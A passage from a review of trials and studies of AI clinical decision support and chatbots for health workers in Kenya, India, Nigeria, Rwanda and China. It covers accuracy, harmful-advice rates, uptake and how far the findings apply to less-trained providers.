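In the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That is fair for the tool they tested. Current models would probably make fewer bad suggestions, which should help because the workers were poor at rejecting them. But the health workers in this study had no medicines to sell and no patient demanding an injection, so a newer model in an ordinary clinic would face obstacles that the tested tool didn't.

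### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which tested whether patients got better. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private company. Most staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a licence to diagnose and prescribe.

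Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the system that officers use to write up each visit. It checks the notes as they write and shows a red alert, which they can ignore, for anything it classes as wrong or harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it kept better records and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

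For the trial, researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others. Between April and July 2025, the officers treated 9,691 patients who agreed to take part. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Agweyu and colleagues had expected more failures. Most people who visit a clinic with a fever or a cough recover whoever treats them, so it is hard for any tool to improve the result. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to measure a modest effect on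 deaths and hospital stays.

Reviewers who read 2,000 of the officers' notes were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool. But officers with and without it prescribed antibiotics correctly about equally often, and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition similarly. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, against an average of nearly four dollars. Visits took 11 minutes either way, and patients were equally satisfied. As in Kano, the AI clearly affected what doctors found in the records but little else.

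Reviewers thought 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts were safe and appropriate. Officers followed these alerts fully in a fifth of cases and partly in more than half, and the reviewers thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28%. A tool that costs four cents a patient may be worth having even if its benefits are small, but officers who ignore good warnings limit those benefits.

### Harmful advice in the same clinics

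An earlier version of the tool, which used GPT-4o, ran only when an officer pressed a button. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had used that version (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). They found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%) and judged 37 of these to be major safety concerns. The most common faults were unsuitable medicines and missing possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the patients' outcomes and found that none had been harmed as a result.

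Some errors arose because the tool lacked local context. It warned about a blood oxygen level of 95%, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude, and it misread "FGC", a Kenyan abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. But reviewers thought that 99% of its comments broadly agreed with local guidelines.

The officers' own notes were less safe than the tool's comments. Before any AI was involved, 547 of the 1,469 notes (37%) contained a safety concern. The tool helped reduce or remove the risk in 118 of those (22%). Of the tool's 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice.

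That comparison probably makes the officers look worse than they were. When the researchers reviewed the 37 major cases, they found that in most of them the tool had either endorsed a mistake the officer had already made or failed to object to it. An officer who then left the notes alone would count as having followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice meant changing something. Officers changed nothing in 62% of visits, so some of the gap between 58% and 22% is likely due to a general tendency to leave notes as they were.

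A chatbot that agrees with a health worker's mistake can still do harm by making the worker more confident. But the patient gets the treatment the worker would have given anyway, so the harm is smaller than if the chatbot had introduced the error.

### How far this applies to shopkeepers and village practitioners

Clinical officers and Nigeria's extension workers train for three years. ASHAs train for a few weeks, and most of the medicine sellers and village practitioners described earlier had no medical training. None of the studies so far in this section tested a chatbot with people who had so little training.

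A chatbot might be more useful to people with less training. In Lagos, the extension workers' answers improved more than the doctors' did, presumably because there was more to add. But a chatbot could also be more dangerous for people with less training to use, because a seller who has never learned what a steroid does can't recognise a bad suggestion to sell one.

Equipment matters too. Penda's officers have laboratories, regular training and a reliable stock of medicines. If a chatbot tells a shopkeeper that a customer needs a sputum test, he can only send the customer away and lose the sale. A chatbot could also easily lead providers to add the right treatment without dropping the unnecessary ones, as the West Bengal training course did.

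### ASHABot, from question to answer

ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, are closer to ordinary intermediaries than any other group whose chatbot use has been studied in detail. Ramjee and colleagues gave the chatbot ASHABot to 20 of them in Rajasthan's Salumbar district for 107 days in 2024, along with 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs.

One ASHA asked aloud about a newborn who was breathing slowly. ASHABot transcribed the Hindi word for breath, "saans", as "saas", which means mother-in-law, and searched its documents using both the Hindi text and an English translation. GPT-4's answer pointed out the probable error and explained what to do about slow breathing. The designers had included both languages because translation alone caused errors. In testing, the program had translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi.

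After each answer, ASHABot offers related questions that the ASHA can ask with a tap. When it has no answer, it passes the question to the nurse-midwives and shows the ASHA its transcript of what she said, so that she can correct it. If the nurse-midwives' answers are tied, it sends the question to more of them. It doesn't tell the ASHA who answered.

The supervisors therefore only get questions that ASHABot has declined to answer. If it confidently gives a wrong answer, the ASHA receives it immediately and no nurse-midwife reviews it. In testing before the launch, Khushi Baby's field workers asked ASHABot 374 questions. It answered 299 and got 9 of those (3%) wrong. At that rate, about 40 of its roughly 1,350 answers to ASHAs' clinical questions during the study would have been wrong. The true number may be lower, because the team fixed the problems it found in testing and its staff monitored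 the conversations.

### What the ASHAs did with it

The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. One of them sent 555, six sent more than 100 each, and two sent none. Of the messages, 1,040 were taps on a suggested question, 470 were spoken and 251 were typed. More than a third were sent between five and nine in the morning, before most visits began. Much of this looks like studying rather than seeking help with the patient in front of them. Studying may be valuable in itself, and one ASHA said she could now answer the questions trainers asked her at monthly meetings.

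ASHAs' colleagues and patients also benefited from ASHABot's answers. One ASHA asked how to protect newborns in a heatwave and played the reply aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues. Another was trying to reassure two women who had heard that a contraceptive injection causes permanent infertility. ASHABot explained that irregular periods are a temporary side effect. She showed the women the answer, and both came for the injection the next morning. The ASHAs in the telephone test often responded to women's worries with health facts that didn't address them, but these two women were worried because of a false claim, so accurate information helped.

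Relying on supervisors was the weak part of the design. ASHABot couldn't answer 264 clinical questions, so it sent 6,915 requests for help to the 15 supervising nurse-midwives. They agreed to look at 1,491 and sent 788 answers. Only 19 questions got an agreed answer, which took an average of 59 hours. By then the ASHA had usually asked someone else.

Nobody paid the nurse-midwives for this extra work, and each question needed responses from three busy people. Some also feared being judged. One said she didn't want a record of her not knowing something that might turn out to be simple. Questions often lacked essential details, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the baby, and the nurse-midwives couldn't ask for them through ASHABot. Jacaranda's arrangement in Kenya, where a paid nurse can phone the woman, costs more but seems much more likely to get an answer.

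Supervisors can be wrong too. ASHABot correctly told one ASHA that iron tablets should be taken in the morning on an empty stomach. Unusually, she ignored it, because she had always believed they should be taken after the evening meal and her nurse-midwife believed the same. Other ASHAs said they would follow ASHABot over their supervisor if the two disagreed, partly because its opening messages mentioned the state health ministry.

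Some ASHAs held back questions because they feared being monitored. One wanted to ask about domestic violence but worried that the records would identify her and the woman concerned. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to ASHABot was reading and replying. A chatbot from an employer or a charity is therefore less private than it may seem, and people are least willing to put some of the most important questions on record.

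Ramjee and colleagues interviewed the ASHAs but didn't visit their patients or compare the ASHAs with others who had no chatbot. Their study shows that ASHAs will use a chatbot and like it, as the health workers in Kano did, but it can't show whether the villagers got better care.

### A hotline, and a recorder

Many health workers have no smartphone or internet connection. In June 2025 PATH and Viamo, a company that provides information over basic phones, began testing a hotline in the Nigerian states of Kano and Oyo, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025). A community health extension worker dials a free number, describes the patient and hears the AI's advice. The first phase was to cover 100 workers and about 3,000 patients. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), a summary of the study, cites an older Nigerian experiment in which extension workers did well when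 they could telephone a physician, and raises the question of whether software could replace the physician.

Medical experts were to read the transcripts the same day. If they found dangerous advice, they would phone the health worker, and the team would try to reach the patient. This is an excellent safeguard, but it would be hard to maintain nationally. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, expert checks would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid their own raters. PATH's two-page document describes the study's design but gives no results.

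The Rwandan study, in which health workers record their consultations and don't receive the AI's suggestions, also has no published results yet. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to collect 800 recordings from 100 workers, with results expected in late 2025. The main question is whether GPT-4 or the health worker makes better decisions about sending patients to a clinic. Panels of GPs will decide the right answer from a transcript, which has the same weakness as the paper reviews in Kano. But the researchers will also follow the patients for up to 14 days and judge the decisions again in light of what happened, which should catch some of what a transcript leaves out.

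### Trials that compare the chatbot with the visit

Two further trials come closer to testing whether a chatbot can substitute for a health worker. Jha and Rice (2026) registered one of them, *Healthcare Provider vs. AI Communication and Chronic Disease Behavior in Rural India*, with 200 health care providers and 2,400 patients with high blood pressure in rural West Bengal. A third of the patients talk to a voice chatbot before they see the provider, a third talk to it afterwards, and a third don't use it. All the providers get training on high blood pressure, and a randomly chosen half also learn how to communicate better with patients.

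How a chatbot could help depends on when patients use it. Before the visit, it could prepare them to ask better questions, as the chatbot in the Sichuan hospital seems to have done. Afterwards, it could explain whatever the provider rushed through.

Testing the chatbot with and without the communication training shows whether it can substitute for a good explanation from a provider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of patients take their tablets properly after seeing a provider without the training, and 50% do if they also use the chatbot. Among patients of trained providers, 50% take them properly without the chatbot and 52% with it. The chatbot would then add only two percentage points for patients of trained providers, compared with ten for patients of the other providers, so it would mostly be supplying what a better provider supplies. If it added 15 points for patients of trained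 providers, the chatbot and the training would be reinforcing each other.

Every patient in this trial sees a provider, so it can't show whether people with a chatbot would stay at home instead of seeing one. Jha and Rice also plan one analysis that leaves out people who engaged little with the chatbot or the training. Those who do engage may already be more careful about their health, so the comparison of everyone as randomly assigned will be more reliable. The treatment period was due to end in May 2026, and the registration, last updated in February, has no results.

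*AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare* (Lin and Yuan, 2026) covers all 140 villages of a mountainous county in Guizhou, in south-west China, where village doctors are few, ageing and often have little formal training. In 35 villages, the doctors learn to use the Ant AFu app and get several weeks of support. In another 35, the doctors get the same training and support, and the researchers also encourage villagers to use the app themselves. The remaining 70 villages carry on as before and get the training later.

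Of all these trials, the comparison between the two groups of 35 comes closest to measuring whether people stop asking an intermediary. Doctors in the second group should see fewer patients if villagers consult the app instead of them, or more if the app sends more people to the doctor than it keeps away. Lin and Yuan will count patients every month. Actors posing as patients will also visit without warning, which should show whether doctors with the app treat people better.

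With about 50 doctors in each of those groups, the trial could miss a modest fall in visits. People in the other villages may also download the app, which would make the groups more alike. The trial began in August 2026 and its intervention can run until September 2027, so it has no results yet. Afterwards, the researchers will take the app away from some of the doctors for a time to see whether they learned from it or only relied on it.
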